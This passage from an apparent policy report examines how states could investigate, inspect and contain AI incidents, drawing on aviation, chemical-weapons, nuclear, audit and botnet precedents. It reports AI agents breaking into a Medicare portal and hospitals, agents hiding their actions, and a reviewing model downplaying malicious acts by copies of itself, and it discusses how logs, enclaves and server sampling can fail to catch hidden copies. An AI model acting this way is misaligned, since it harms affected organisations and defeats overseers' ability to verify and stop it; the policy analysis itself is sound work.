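OpenAI was forthcoming in several respects. It first provided about 285 transcripts that its staff had selected by looking for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out gaps, it invited them back and supplied almost 1,200 from a broader search. METR accepted no payment, though it used about $400,000 in free computing credits.

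But OpenAI also chose the dates and subjects and could remove any non-public information from the published text. The agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and the company's response were out of scope. Wijk and colleagues write that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that they knew a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, and there is no sign that those conclusions are wrong, but an investigator with a legal right to enter would not have had to consider whether developers would invite outsiders back.

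A commenter under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for these terms and asked for the access and editorial independence that American air accident investigators have. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* points out that the company's own account quotes almost none of the agents' reasoning, while the outside report includes up to thirty excerpts.

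The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The model sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing and described a plainly malicious act as less serious than it was. Wijk and colleagues found no deliberate deception but could not rule it out. A joint investigation could reduce this risk by letting two institutes analyse the same records with models from different developers and compare the results.

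### Evaluators who are already inside

An outside team can start sooner if it already works at the company. In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September both companies and four others signed a White House accord that provides for outside auditors but is not legally binding. The Australian parliamentary committee's recommendation would go further, because its embedded experts would report safety findings and incidents.

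METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 is a precedent for audits by consent. According to The Decoder, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and much unpublished information. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, including some in which they tried to hide what they had done.

An embedded evaluator could have learned of the Medicare breach by 12 August, when OpenAI's security team had it on record, but she might not have been allowed to tell Australia. METR (2026) sorts the information it holds by sensitivity and places developers' "internal incidents" in the highest category, behind strict information barriers. Such barriers are reasonable, since developers would share much less without them, but they can prevent an evaluator from warning a foreign government. A pact would need an exception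 allowing an evaluator who learns of harm to a foreign organisation to tell the host government and, if the host does nothing within a day or two, the affected state.

### Joint investigations in the EU

The EU's AI Act gives public authorities rights of access that do not depend on an invitation. National authorities and the European Commission can propose joint investigations into types of high-risk system that pose a serious risk in two or more member states, and the AI Office helps coordinate them. If an authority cannot complete an investigation because it lacks information about the general-purpose model inside a product, it can ask the AI Office for help. The office must supply any information it considers relevant within 30 days.

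The Commission can also evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These rules solve the main problem of the METR investigation for 27 countries, because Estonia, for example, can benefit from the Commission's power over a large American company. They would need changes to work in a wider pact. The joint investigations cover high-risk systems such as those used in hiring or border control, so they probably wouldn't cover an internal research agent like the one in the Medicare case. The 30 days suit a product inquiry better than an emergency. The Act also gives a country outside the EU no right to take part, even if the same agent has broken into its hospitals.

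### When a company holds the wreckage

Much of Annex 13 would work for AI with hardly any changes, but the rules on evidence would not.

| Annex 13 rule | Could an AI pact adopt it? |
|---|---|
| Investigators look for causes, and others deal with blame | Yes |
| The investigating body is independent of the regulator | Yes, though a safety institute that tested the model should not lead |
| Participating states comment on the draft, and the lead state amends it or appends the comments | Yes |
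| A preliminary report should appear within 30 days, and a final one within 12 months if possible | Yes |
| States that receive safety recommendations reply within 90 days | Yes |
| The state where the accident happened leads | Only if the harm is mostly in one state |
| The states of registry, operator, design and manufacture take part | Yes, but the equivalents are the host states of the developer and of the computers, and the state of the customer who ran the agent |
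| A state that is involved only through its casualties gets limited rights | No, an affected state needs full participation |
| States share the relevant information available to them | Only if the host state can first obtain it from the company |
| The lead state secures the evidence and controls it | No |

The rule that separates investigation from blame would suit AI particularly well, because the staff who know why an agent misbehaved may fear for their jobs or their company's legal position. Under Annex 13, governments are also supposed to direct requests for records to whoever first produced them. A prosecutor in an AI case would likewise request records from the developer instead of the investigators. Companies might use a no-blame investigation to avoid consequences, but the settlement with Boeing suggests that prosecutors can prevent this as long as they can open their own case.

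Deciding which state should lead is harder. An aircraft crashes in one place, but an AI incident can affect many countries at once. OpenAI's notices, for example, went to more than 100 organisations around the world. If every affected state opened its own investigation, the company might have to answer the same questions dozens of times. Under Annex 13, the state that registered the aircraft leads the investigation of an accident on the high seas. The closest equivalent for an AI incident spread over many countries is the developer's host state. That state has the best access to the evidence but also a motive to protect its company. Observers from third countries, which ICAO's new guidance makes optional, should therefore be compulsory.

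The evidence rules fail because they assume the wreckage lies within the lead state's territory. Ethiopia could guard the crash site and decide who read the recorders. It still needed design data from Boeing, but it could compare the company's explanations with evidence Boeing did not control. After the Medicare breach, Australia could check OpenAI's account only against the portal's records. Under these rules, the United States would have had to share the relevant information "available to it", but it may have had none.

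AI evidence has an advantage over wreckage because investigators can copy logs exactly and rerun a model many times to see how often it repeats the behaviour. For this to work, a developer's duty to preserve its logs would have to cover the exact model version too, and official investigators would need a legal right to examine both. OpenAI kept its internal model but did not let anyone rerun it for the METR investigation.

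Developers will resist sending logs and model weights abroad. Annex 13 suggests a compromise, because it lets the lead state delegate part of an investigation. Australia could have led the Medicare investigation and delegated the examination of the model and the logs to an American body, so that the weights stayed in the United States. An Australian representative would have attended the examination with the same rights as an American one in Addis Ababa, including the right to suggest questions and to see all the evidence.

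All of this requires the host state's consent. If the state where an accident happened neither investigates nor answers a request to delegate the investigation within 30 days, Annex 13 recommends that the requesting state investigate "with such information as is available". The requesting state gains no right to enter the other state's territory or see its evidence. In the Medicare case, Australia would have had only the portal's records and OpenAI's email.

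## Inspections between parties that do not trust each other

An inspection uses a right of access to check whether a party's declarations are true or whether it has kept its obligations. The party accepts this right in advance, usually when it joins a treaty, and may regret it by the time inspectors ask to enter. METR and Redwood could examine OpenAI's agents only because the company invited them. Inspectors acting under a treaty don't need an invitation, although the party may still refuse to let them in.

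Suppose the United States tells China that the agent from the Chengdu hospital is now off. China would like to send engineers to the data centre in Oregon to check, but no agreement gives it that right. Governments have agreed to let rivals inspect chemical plants, nuclear sites and company accounts, with very different results.

### The challenge inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and most of their visits are routine checks of sites that states have declared. By August 2025 they had carried out 4,891 inspections of chemical companies, according to OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025).

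A challenge inspection is for places that a state may be hiding. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention (*Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site) lets any member demand an inspection of any location under another member's control, and the accused state must allow it. The timetable below combines that article with the detailed rules in *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the same site.

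| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Request | The accuser names the country, the point of entry, the size and type of site, the suspected breach and the information behind the suspicion. It can hold back the exact location for now |
| Within 12 hours of the request | The OPCW's Executive Council may vote to stop the inspection |
| At least 12 hours before the team lands | The accused state learns which site the team will inspect |
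| Within 24 hours of landing | The accused state accepts the requested perimeter or proposes a larger one |
| Within 36 hours of landing | The team reaches the perimeter and starts to watch the exits |
| Within 108 hours of landing | The team gets inside |
| Up to 84 hours in total | The inspection lasts no longer than this unless the accused state agrees |
| Within 72 hours of the team's return | The team submits a preliminary report |
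| Within 30 days of the inspection's end | The final report is due |

The inspection goes ahead unless 31 of the Council's 41 members agree that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote, and a member that stays away in effect supports the inspection. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, reports that 28 specialists at a workshop in Washington thought a blocking vote extremely unlikely.

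The accused state can gain more time by arguing about the perimeter. Including the 12 hours' notice, it may have five days before anyone enters the site. Inspectors can check lorries on the way out, but the treaty exempts people and their private cars, so staff could drive home with incriminating papers. Access is much faster at most sites the state has already declared. There the team must reach the perimeter within 24 hours, and only a briefing of at most three hours may delay its entry.

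Once the team is inside, the host may limit what inspectors see, an arrangement called managed access. It may cover equipment, log off computers, remove papers, or restrict inspectors to a random sample of rooms that they pick. In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern another way, and it may not use secrecy to hide a breach. British officials who ran trial inspections at their own government's sites concluded that even the most sensitive buildings could allow some form of access.

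Managed access can restrict inspectors too much, however. The OPCW's chemical analysis software can withhold part of its results to protect trade secrets. At the strictest setting, it reports only whether a sample contains any of the chemicals under the tightest controls. According to Tucker, the chemist then cannot tell how good the match is, or even whether the machine is working properly.

The final report must assess how much access and cooperation the inspectors received, so obstruction leaves a record. The accuser may also ask to send an observer. In one British exercise, the hosts shut an overly curious observer in a small room for the whole inspection, and he called a press conference to accuse them of a cover-up.

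### Why nobody has requested one

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, although states have often accused others of violating the treaty. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran, and Cuba had accused the United States.

The workshop participants gave several reasons why a government might hesitate to request a challenge inspection. Inspectors need precise information, which may expose the spy or satellite that supplied it. The accused government may respond by requesting a challenge inspection of its accuser. Many governments would also see a request made without private talks beforehand as an insult, but such talks give a violator time to remove evidence.

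An inspection that finds nothing can also leave the accuser worse off. Suppose a government is 80 per cent sure that a plant makes nerve gas, and that inspectors would find proof half the time if it did. The inspection then has a 40 per cent chance of finding proof. If the inspectors find nothing, the government should still think it 67 per cent likely that the plant makes nerve gas (0.4 ÷ 0.6), while the plant's owners tell the world that the OPCW has cleared them.

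No member state requested a challenge inspection in Syria, partly out of concern for the procedure itself. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, writes that members seemed to fear the political risks of a formal request, and that a badly executed inspection could have damaged the procedure. In 2013 the Executive Council had created a stronger version for Syria, which it could not stop once a member named a site, but no member used that either. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested an inspection in April 2018 instead of launching air strikes.

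OPCW members have preferred missions that the host agrees to. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) lists such operations in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and Britain. These missions are easier to arrange but also easier to discredit. The mission that investigated chemical attacks in Syria depended on what the Syrian and later the Russian government would support, and Trapp thinks this exposed it to charges of bias. Britain still favored the host's cooperation in November 2026, when the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* asked Sudan to investigate reports of chemical weapons use in Sudan and share the findings.

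Disuse has also left many members unprepared for inspections. As of May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not named an airport or other point of entry for inspectors, and 107 had not given the OPCW any information on radio frequencies. The OPCW is also short of money. Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security* reports that its director-general warned in October that late payments by members, above all the United States, might force the organization to cut core activities.

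The right to demand a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention has never been used, but it might still deter cheating. Nobody can count the weapons that states decided not to make because of it, though it did not stop Syria's government from hiding some of its weapons after joining. For an AI pact, the safer lesson is that a right to inspect may go unused if only a rival government can invoke it, and only by making an accusation. It would help if a neutral body started inspections automatically after certain events, such as a developer's failure to confirm control of its agents by a deadline.

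### Romania and North Korea

The IAEA can start an inspection itself. States without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare their nuclear material, and the agency checks the declarations on routine visits. If the agency finds the information inadequate, it can request a special inspection of other places. Its governing board reaffirmed this right in February 1992, after inspectors in Iraq discovered a weapons programme that routine visits had missed.

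Romania's new government, which had replaced the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, asked the IAEA for a special inspection in 1992. The inspectors confirmed that the old government had secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985. The new government had no reason to protect the people who had broken the rules. The IAEA's board reported the finding to the UN Security Council for information only, and nobody punished Romania.

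North Korea said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. IAEA laboratories analysed samples from its Yongbyon site and found signs that it had done so more than once. American satellite photographs showed two places nearby that appeared to hold nuclear waste. Waste from each round of separation has its own chemical signature, so samples from these places could have shown whether North Korea's account was true. On 9 February 1993, the IAEA's head, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection of both.

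In 1993, North Korea refused to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect two suspected nuclear waste sites, which it called military. On 12 March it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in April the IAEA's board referred the case to the Security Council. A deal with the United States in October 1994 froze the Yongbyon reactor but let North Korea put off the inspection for years. The deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

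The request was useful even though it was refused, because an innocent state would have had much less reason to refuse. But the refusal was informative only because earlier routine inspections had produced samples that contradicted the state's declaration. An AI inspectorate that first arrived during an emergency would have no samples and no declaration to compare them with.

The IAEA's Additional Protocol of 1997, which most countries have since accepted, lets inspectors visit many more places than earlier agreements did. Inspectors must give 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site, but they don't have to allege a violation. The protocol also provides for managed access, which lets the inspected country protect sensitive information during a visit.

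### Auditors in Hong Kong

Since 2002, American law has required the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of all companies listed in the United States. The PCAOB reads the auditors' working papers, which include bank confirmations, contracts and notes of conversations with the client. China refused for years to let it inspect audit firms on the mainland and in Hong Kong.

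Beijing said it was concerned about state secrets. The audit working papers for an oil company, for example, may mention reserves, pipelines or dealings with ministries. Chinese rules from 2009 required the papers to stay in the country, and a securities law that took effect in 2020 barred foreign regulators from gathering evidence there directly. A 2013 agreement allowed the PCAOB to ask Chinese regulators for documents in particular cases, but the PCAOB said it received too little.

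In 2020 the Chinese chain Luckin Coffee admitted that it had fabricated roughly $300 million in sales. That December, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which bans trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB cannot inspect its auditor for three years in a row. Congress later cut the limit to two years. In December 2021 the PCAOB formally determined that China was blocking its inspections, which put well over a hundred companies at risk of losing their American listings.

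The two sides signed an agreement on 26 August 2022. By the American account, it had these terms:

- The PCAOB alone chooses which firms and audits to inspect, without consulting Chinese authorities.
- Inspectors see complete working papers with nothing blacked out, and may keep what they need to support their findings.
- They can view some sensitive material, such as personal data, only on site.
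- They can interview and take testimony from anyone involved in the audits.

China's securities regulator emphasised that the Americans would obtain the papers through Chinese authorities, who would also take part in the interviews. This arrangement let Washington announce full access and Beijing announce that no foreign regulator was operating alone on Chinese soil, and both claims can be true.

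More than 30 PCAOB staff worked in Hong Kong for nine weeks that autumn, inspecting KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. They chose eight audits to review, including some of state-owned companies. In December the PCAOB withdrew its finding that China was blocking its inspections. In reports published in May 2023, it identified serious deficiencies in all four KPMG audits and three of the four PwC audits, where the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions. These critical findings made the inspections more convincing.

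Inspectors kept their access over the next two years. They returned in 2023, and that November the PCAOB fined three Chinese firms a total of more than $7 million, mostly because staff at PwC had cheated on internal training tests. By the end of 2024, the PCAOB had not renewed its finding against China. In 2025 the threat came from the American side, when the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB, but the measure failed in the Senate.

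This is the most encouraging precedent for AI because the two governments that matter most were already rivals and the records belonged to private firms. As with the 737 MAX, the leverage was access to a foreign market, but this time the penalty was automatic.

The agreement is a limited model for AI inspections. Two weeks before it was signed, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange, so China may have removed some of its most sensitive companies before the inspectors arrived. A military AI laboratory sells nothing abroad, so the threat of a market ban wouldn't make it admit inspectors. An AI agent can also move while governments negotiate, unlike the working papers from last year's audit.

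### What inspectors in Oregon would need to find out

How hard an AI inspection would be depends on the claim that the inspectors have come to check.

| Claim | What could check it | How ready is it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has stopped on these machines | Inspectors watch the power or network connection go off, and the victim sees the traffic end | Exists |
| The stored model is the one that ran | A digital fingerprint recorded earlier, and reruns of a sample of the logs | Fingerprints exist; reruns under mutual distrust are at the research stage |
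| Nobody has altered the logs since | Fingerprints of the logs, lodged with an outsider at the time | Exists, if someone set it up beforehand |
| The logs record everything the agent did | Comparison with victims' records and with independent recorders | Partial |
| No copy is running in this data centre | Monitoring devices and random checks | Partial; monitoring devices are mostly prototypes |
| No copy is running anywhere | | No method |

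The fingerprint in the table is a short number that a standard program computes from a file. Changing a single character in the file changes the number, but the number does not reveal what the file contains. A developer can therefore give a foreign government the fingerprint of a model without revealing its weights.

The chemical weapons timetable would be far too slow for AI inspections. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A technician could carry that out in a pocket or send it over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection in about 13 minutes. The host could send it hundreds of times in its five days. Someone would have to record or cut the data centre's outgoing traffic as soon as an inspection was requested, before the inspectors set out. Declaring data centres in advance would also help, as it does with chemical plants.

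Managed access would need new rules for AI inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets an inspected state protect sensitive information by logging off its computers, which are incidental in a chemical plant but are what AI inspectors would come to examine. The inspectors would also need different expertise. In 2002 the OPCW did not recruit specialists in computer forensics.

American law could slow inspections further. If the owner of a chemical plant refuses entry, officials need a warrant, and if three companies own parts of the site and all refuse, officials need three warrants. At a data center in Oregon, the cloud provider may own the machines, the developer may own the model weights, and a customer may own the data, so inspectors could need three warrants there too.

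### Supervised questions and sealed chips

The simplest method needs no new technology. Inspectors bring questions, the developer's staff run the searches on the company's own machines, and both sides watch the screen. Inspectors from the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, read view-only papers in a similar way. The weak point is that the developer may have doctored the records before the inspectors arrived.

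Evidence from the victim can expose a developer that has deleted part of its log. Suppose the hospital in Chengdu recorded 30 contacts with the agent, and the developer deleted a random tenth of its log. The chance that all 30 contacts still appear is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent, so the inspectors would almost certainly notice. But a developer that knows what the hospital recorded can keep those 30 entries and delete others. China should therefore withhold some of its evidence until the search is under way.

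A secure enclave is a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. It is meant to remove the need to trust the host's staff. The developer loads the weights, the inspectors load their test, and only the agreed result comes out, along with a statement signed by the chip that identifies the program it ran. Nvidia sells AI chips with this feature. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Christoph Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that ran standard safety tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 in this way.

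Enclaves protect against a dishonest administrator better than against a dishonest state. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract secret keys from the newest Intel and AMD enclaves and forge their signed statements. The attack also undermined Nvidia's enclaves. It requires physical access to the machine, and chipmakers say their enclaves are not designed to resist attackers who have that access. The host of an inspection has it because the machine is in its own building.

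Both sides must also trust the chip's manufacturer. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that the chips had a back door. Beijing is unlikely to accept a certificate from an American chip as proof that an American company has told the truth. The inspectors could bring their own machine, but then the developer would worry about the security of its model's weights. A machine that both sides had inspected and sealed might satisfy them, but it would have to be ready before the emergency.

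If the two sides had such a machine, they could check logs by rerunning a sample of recorded prompts on the stored model and comparing the answers with the recorded ones. Small numerical differences between chips make exact matches unreliable, but Adam Karvonen and colleagues showed in *DiFR* (2025) how to allow for them. Their test could detect whether a provider had run a compressed version of the model it claimed to run, using about 300 tokens (word fragments) of output. The method cannot find events that nobody logged, because it tests only the records that the host produces.

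### Watching the chips

Hardware records could help inspectors find events missing from the logs. If a chip kept a tamper-proof tally of its work, inspectors could compare the tally with the logs and ask about any unexplained hours. No large data centre is known to keep such records for foreign inspectors. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software that can estimate where a chip is, but inspectors can't tell from a chip's location what it is running.

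Inspectors could also use devices outside the chips, such as power meters and network recorders, which are ordinary products. A sudden fall in both power and traffic is good evidence that a cluster has stopped. It is much harder to tell from power and encrypted traffic which model a busy cluster is running. Mauricio Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), reviewed built-in chip features, attached monitoring devices and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower protection. They concluded that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI, but that many of the technologies still had to be built or tested against determined cheats.

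The review covers activity on thousands of advanced chips. An escaped agent needs far fewer, because running a model takes much less computing power than training one. For many models, a single server with eight chips may be enough to run one copy.

Suppose a data centre has 1,000 servers and ten of them are running hidden copies. If inspectors examine 50 servers at random, they have a 40 per cent chance of picking at least one of the ten. For a 95 per cent chance, they must examine about 260. If only one server has a copy, they must examine 950 for the same chance. These figures assume that the copies stay on the same servers and that the inspectors would recognise them, and neither is certain.

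Outside the declared data centres, inspectors would not know where to look. Syria's chemical weapons were easier to find than a copied file would be, yet the OPCW could not verify that Syria's declaration was complete. The government declared 26 sites, while information given to the OPCW pointed to more than 100 others, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Inspectors confirmed the discovery of dozens of hidden munitions only in May 2026, about 17 months after rebels overthrew the government that hid them.

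In an emergency, it therefore seems best to give inspectors narrow questions. They could check the developer's answers about where the agent went and whether it has stopped running on the inspected servers. They could also ask whether its weights left the site, but they could answer that only if network traffic was being recorded before the incident. Even if Chinese engineers were convinced that the agent in Oregon was off, they would still have to watch the hospitals for another copy.

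## Joint action to stop a running system

Containment means stopping a running AI system or limiting what it can reach. Inspectors in Oregon could check whether the agent from the Chengdu hospital was off, but they could not turn it off themselves. Several organisations might each be able to do part of that job.

### Who can switch off what

Most AI agents have two parts. A model decides what to do next, and an ordinary program carries out its decisions and keeps track of the task. Usually the model runs on machines that the developer controls, and the program contacts it over the internet before every step. If the developer cuts off access to the model, the agent halts, wherever the program is running. But anyone with a copy of the model's weights can run both parts on their own or rented machines, and the developer can't halt that agent by cutting off access.

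| Who acts | What they can do | If the model is on the developer's machines | If a copy of the weights is elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | End an account's access, or stop the model for everyone | Halts the agent within minutes | Does nothing to the copy |
| Cloud provider | Suspend the computers that a customer rents | Stops the program | Stops any copy on its own machines |
| Network operator | Block traffic to and from known addresses | Cuts the agent off until it finds another route | The same, but the copy keeps running |
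| Affected organisation | Disconnect its systems, change passwords, repair the flaw | Protects only itself | Protects only itself |
| Government | Order any of the others to act, or seize machines, within its jurisdiction | One order to the developer may be enough | Needs an order in every country where a copy runs |

Once other people have a model's weights, its developer can no longer shut down every copy, which would have been the fastest way to stop it. If the copies run on machines that their users own, cloud providers can't help either, and police have to find each machine. The Oxford statement's demand that developers be able to terminate a system "including all copies" is realistic only while nobody else has the weights, so it cannot be met for models whose weights are already public.

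The developer also has to decide whether to close one account or stop the model for everyone. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts incidents into three severity classes and matches them to specific scenarios, so that the response is proportionate to the danger.

### Governments against Grok

In early 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok, which ran on Elon Musk's social network X, made sexualised images of real people. Grok was doing what its users asked, so nobody had lost control of it. xAI could have stopped it at any time, and governments only had to get the company to do so.

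The dates below come mainly from Lhomedet (2026), Global Government Forum's *Governments take action against Grok AI tool over sexualised images*; Berry (2026), *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*; and The Herald's *Elon Musk's Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026).

| Date in January 2026 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | Two French lawmakers | Contacted the public prosecutor, whose office then began to investigate |
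| 2 January | xAI | Said that it was fixing lapses in its safeguards |
| 5 January | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator | Said that it had made "urgent contact" with X and xAI |
| 8 January | European Commission | Extended an order to X to keep all internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026 |
| 8 January | xAI | Limited image generation to paying subscribers |
| 10 January | Indonesia | Blocked Grok temporarily |
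| 11 January | Malaysia | Blocked Grok temporarily |
| 12 January | Ofcom | Opened a formal investigation of X |
| 26 January | European Commission | Opened a formal investigation |

In early January, India's IT ministry also ordered X to prevent Grok from generating obscene content, according to Storyboard18's *Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok over surge in non-consensual AI-generated sexual imagery*.

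None of these accounts mentions a joint order or demand. Indonesia and Malaysia may have consulted each other, since they acted a day apart, but each announced its own block. The others acted under their own laws. Ofcom, for instance, is examining whether X met its duties under Britain's Online Safety Act, according to Engadget's *UK regulator Ofcom opens a formal investigation into X over CSAM scandal*.

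Acting separately worked better for the 737 MAX than for Grok, because a government that closed its airspace protected everyone beneath it. Malaysia's block kept people in Malaysia from using Grok, but users elsewhere could still make images of Malaysians, which only xAI and X could stop. X later announced that it had blocked users from creating illegal images, and pressure from so many governments probably contributed. At Grok's peak rate of about 6,700 images an hour, each day of delay meant about 160,000 more images. A joint demand on 5 January might have brought the change several days earlier, though Musk might have resisted that too.

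### The Emotet takedown

Police have more experience with systems that nobody can stop from one place, such as botnets. A botnet is a network of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely, usually without the owners noticing. The malicious program Emotet, which researchers discovered in 2014, spread through email attachments. Its operators sold access to the infected computers to other criminals, who used it to steal data or install ransomware.

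The Emotet malware ran on several hundred servers around the world, partly so that it could survive losing some of them. Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) lists eight countries that worked together against it: the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, Britain, France, Lithuania, Canada and Ukraine. Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, coordinated the operation with Europol, the EU's police agency.

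Britain's National Crime Agency and its foreign partners first had to map the servers, which took nearly two years, according to ITPro's *Europol takes down 'dangerous' Emotet botnet*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* describes how foreign police, working with the FBI, gained lawful access to some of the servers and found the addresses of about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected since April 2020. More than 45,000 of them were in the United States.

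The takedown of Emotet began on 26 January 2021. Police took control of its servers and searched properties in Ukraine. On servers in their own jurisdictions, they replaced the malware with a police file. Emotet made infected computers fetch updates, so these computers downloaded the police file, which cut their connection to the criminals. The file did not remove other malware that had already got in through Emotet.

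The clean-up involved many more countries than the takedown. The FBI told more than 20 American hosting companies that their networks contained compromised addresses, and its staff abroad alerted authorities in more than 50 countries. National computer emergency response teams received information to help them notify victims. On 25 April, police triggered a mass uninstall of Emotet from the infected computers.

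Emotet returned almost ten months after the takedown, The Record reported in *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation*. Researchers at Cisco Talos noticed that another botnet, Trickbot, had begun downloading a new version of Emotet onto the computers it controlled. At first the new Emotet sent far less spam than the old one at its peak. Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken* cites research that attributes much of the comeback to the group behind the Conti ransomware. The police had removed the servers and the infections, but somebody still had the code and other criminals still wanted the service.

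A runaway AI agent could be harder to stop than Emotet. Emotet's infected computers depended on the criminals' servers, so the police could take over the whole network from the inside. Copies of an agent that have their own weights don't need a central server, and nothing would require them to install an update from the police. But Emotet could run on almost any office computer, while a large model needs expensive chips that most people have to rent. Cloud providers can search their own records for suspicious customers, which is easier than finding 1.6 million infected machines.

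### Operation Endgame

Takedowns of this kind have since become regular. Under Operation Endgame, police and prosecutors from a group of mostly Western countries have worked together since 2022 against the malware that criminals use to break into computers. Figures for four of its action weeks come from Fortune (2024), The Star's *EU, US authorities take down malware network* (2025), a Eurojust statement of November 2025 and Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026).

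| Action week | Servers taken down | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | More than 100 | More than 2,000 internet domains seized, four arrests |
| May 2025 | More than 300 | International arrest warrants for 20 suspects |
| November 2025 | 1,025 | 20 domains seized, one arrest |
| June 2026 | 326 | 142 domains neutralised, 27 million stolen data sets recovered |

The action week of 15–19 June 2026 involved Germany, Belgium, Denmark, France, the Netherlands, Britain, the United States and Canada. It targeted three malicious programs: SocGholish, which poses as a browser update; StealC, which steals passwords; and Amadey, which installs other malware. Eurojust brought the authorities together beforehand to plan the week and set up a channel for the judicial follow-up. Europol passed information between the police forces in real time.

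Some targets have come back between action weeks. The May 2025 operation went after new variants and successor groups that had emerged since the 2024 takedowns, according to Securing Industry's *Operation ENDGAME cracks down on ransomware*. Its targets included Trickbot, the botnet that had helped revive Emotet. Eurojust published its account of the June 2026 operation five days after the operation ended, too soon to know whether those three programs would recover.

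Governments should expect to have to stop AI agents repeatedly too, and a permanent team can do this faster than one that has to form each time. Operation Endgame is weaker evidence that rival governments could work together this way, because all eight countries in the June operation belong to NATO.

### The police officers on call

The main treaty for this sort of cooperation is the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which opened for signature in 2001. CADE's *Papua New Guinea joins Budapest Convention on cybercrime* (2026) reports 82 parties. China and Russia are not among them.

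Article 35 of the Budapest Convention requires each party to have a contact point that answers at any hour. Eurojust's *24/7 Points of Contact under Article 35 of the Budapest Convention* (2022) lists what the contacts must do or arrange: give technical advice (for example, on stopping or tracing an attack), preserve data, collect evidence, provide legal information and locate suspects. The convention's secretariat tests twice a year whether the contact details still work.

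Many police officers don't use the network. In a survey of EU officers that Eurojust cites, 31 per cent said that their department had successfully requested data through it in the previous year, and 40 per cent cited a lack of awareness of it. Most contact points are in police forces. Only a few of the 81 parties that had a contact point in November 2025 had put one in a cybersecurity agency, according to the Council of Europe's *Functioning of the 24/7 Network of contact points* (2025).

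The contacts mainly handle requests to preserve data, as the Council of Europe's *Functioning of the 24/7 Network of contact points* (2024) notes. Preserving data stops a company from deleting evidence but leaves the computer running. Article 35 does not oblige a country to suspend a server at another country's request.

A Second Additional Protocol would speed up the exchange of evidence. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2022) gives the text. Under its ordinary procedure, a country has 45 days to serve a foreign order on a service provider, which then has up to 20 days to say who rents an account or 45 days to hand over records of its traffic. In an emergency, the protocol offers faster routes:

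- Contact points can ask each other to get stored data from a provider immediately, without a formal request for legal assistance (Article 9).
- Countries must have staff on call at all hours for urgent formal requests, and must answer them "on a rapidly expedited basis" (Article 10).
- Countries can form joint investigation teams, whose members ask their own authorities to act at home without a formal request from the others (Article 12). They may use what they learn to prevent an emergency.

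The protocol defines an emergency as a significant and imminent risk to someone's life or safety. The hospital in Chengdu would qualify, but the Medicare portal would not. A request must also concern a specific criminal investigation and name the offence, which is awkward when an agent breaks in without anyone intending it. Police can open an investigation before they know whether anyone committed a crime, so this requirement would probably not block a request on the first night. The larger limitation is that the emergency procedures are designed to obtain data and evidence, and do not oblige anyone to switch a system off.

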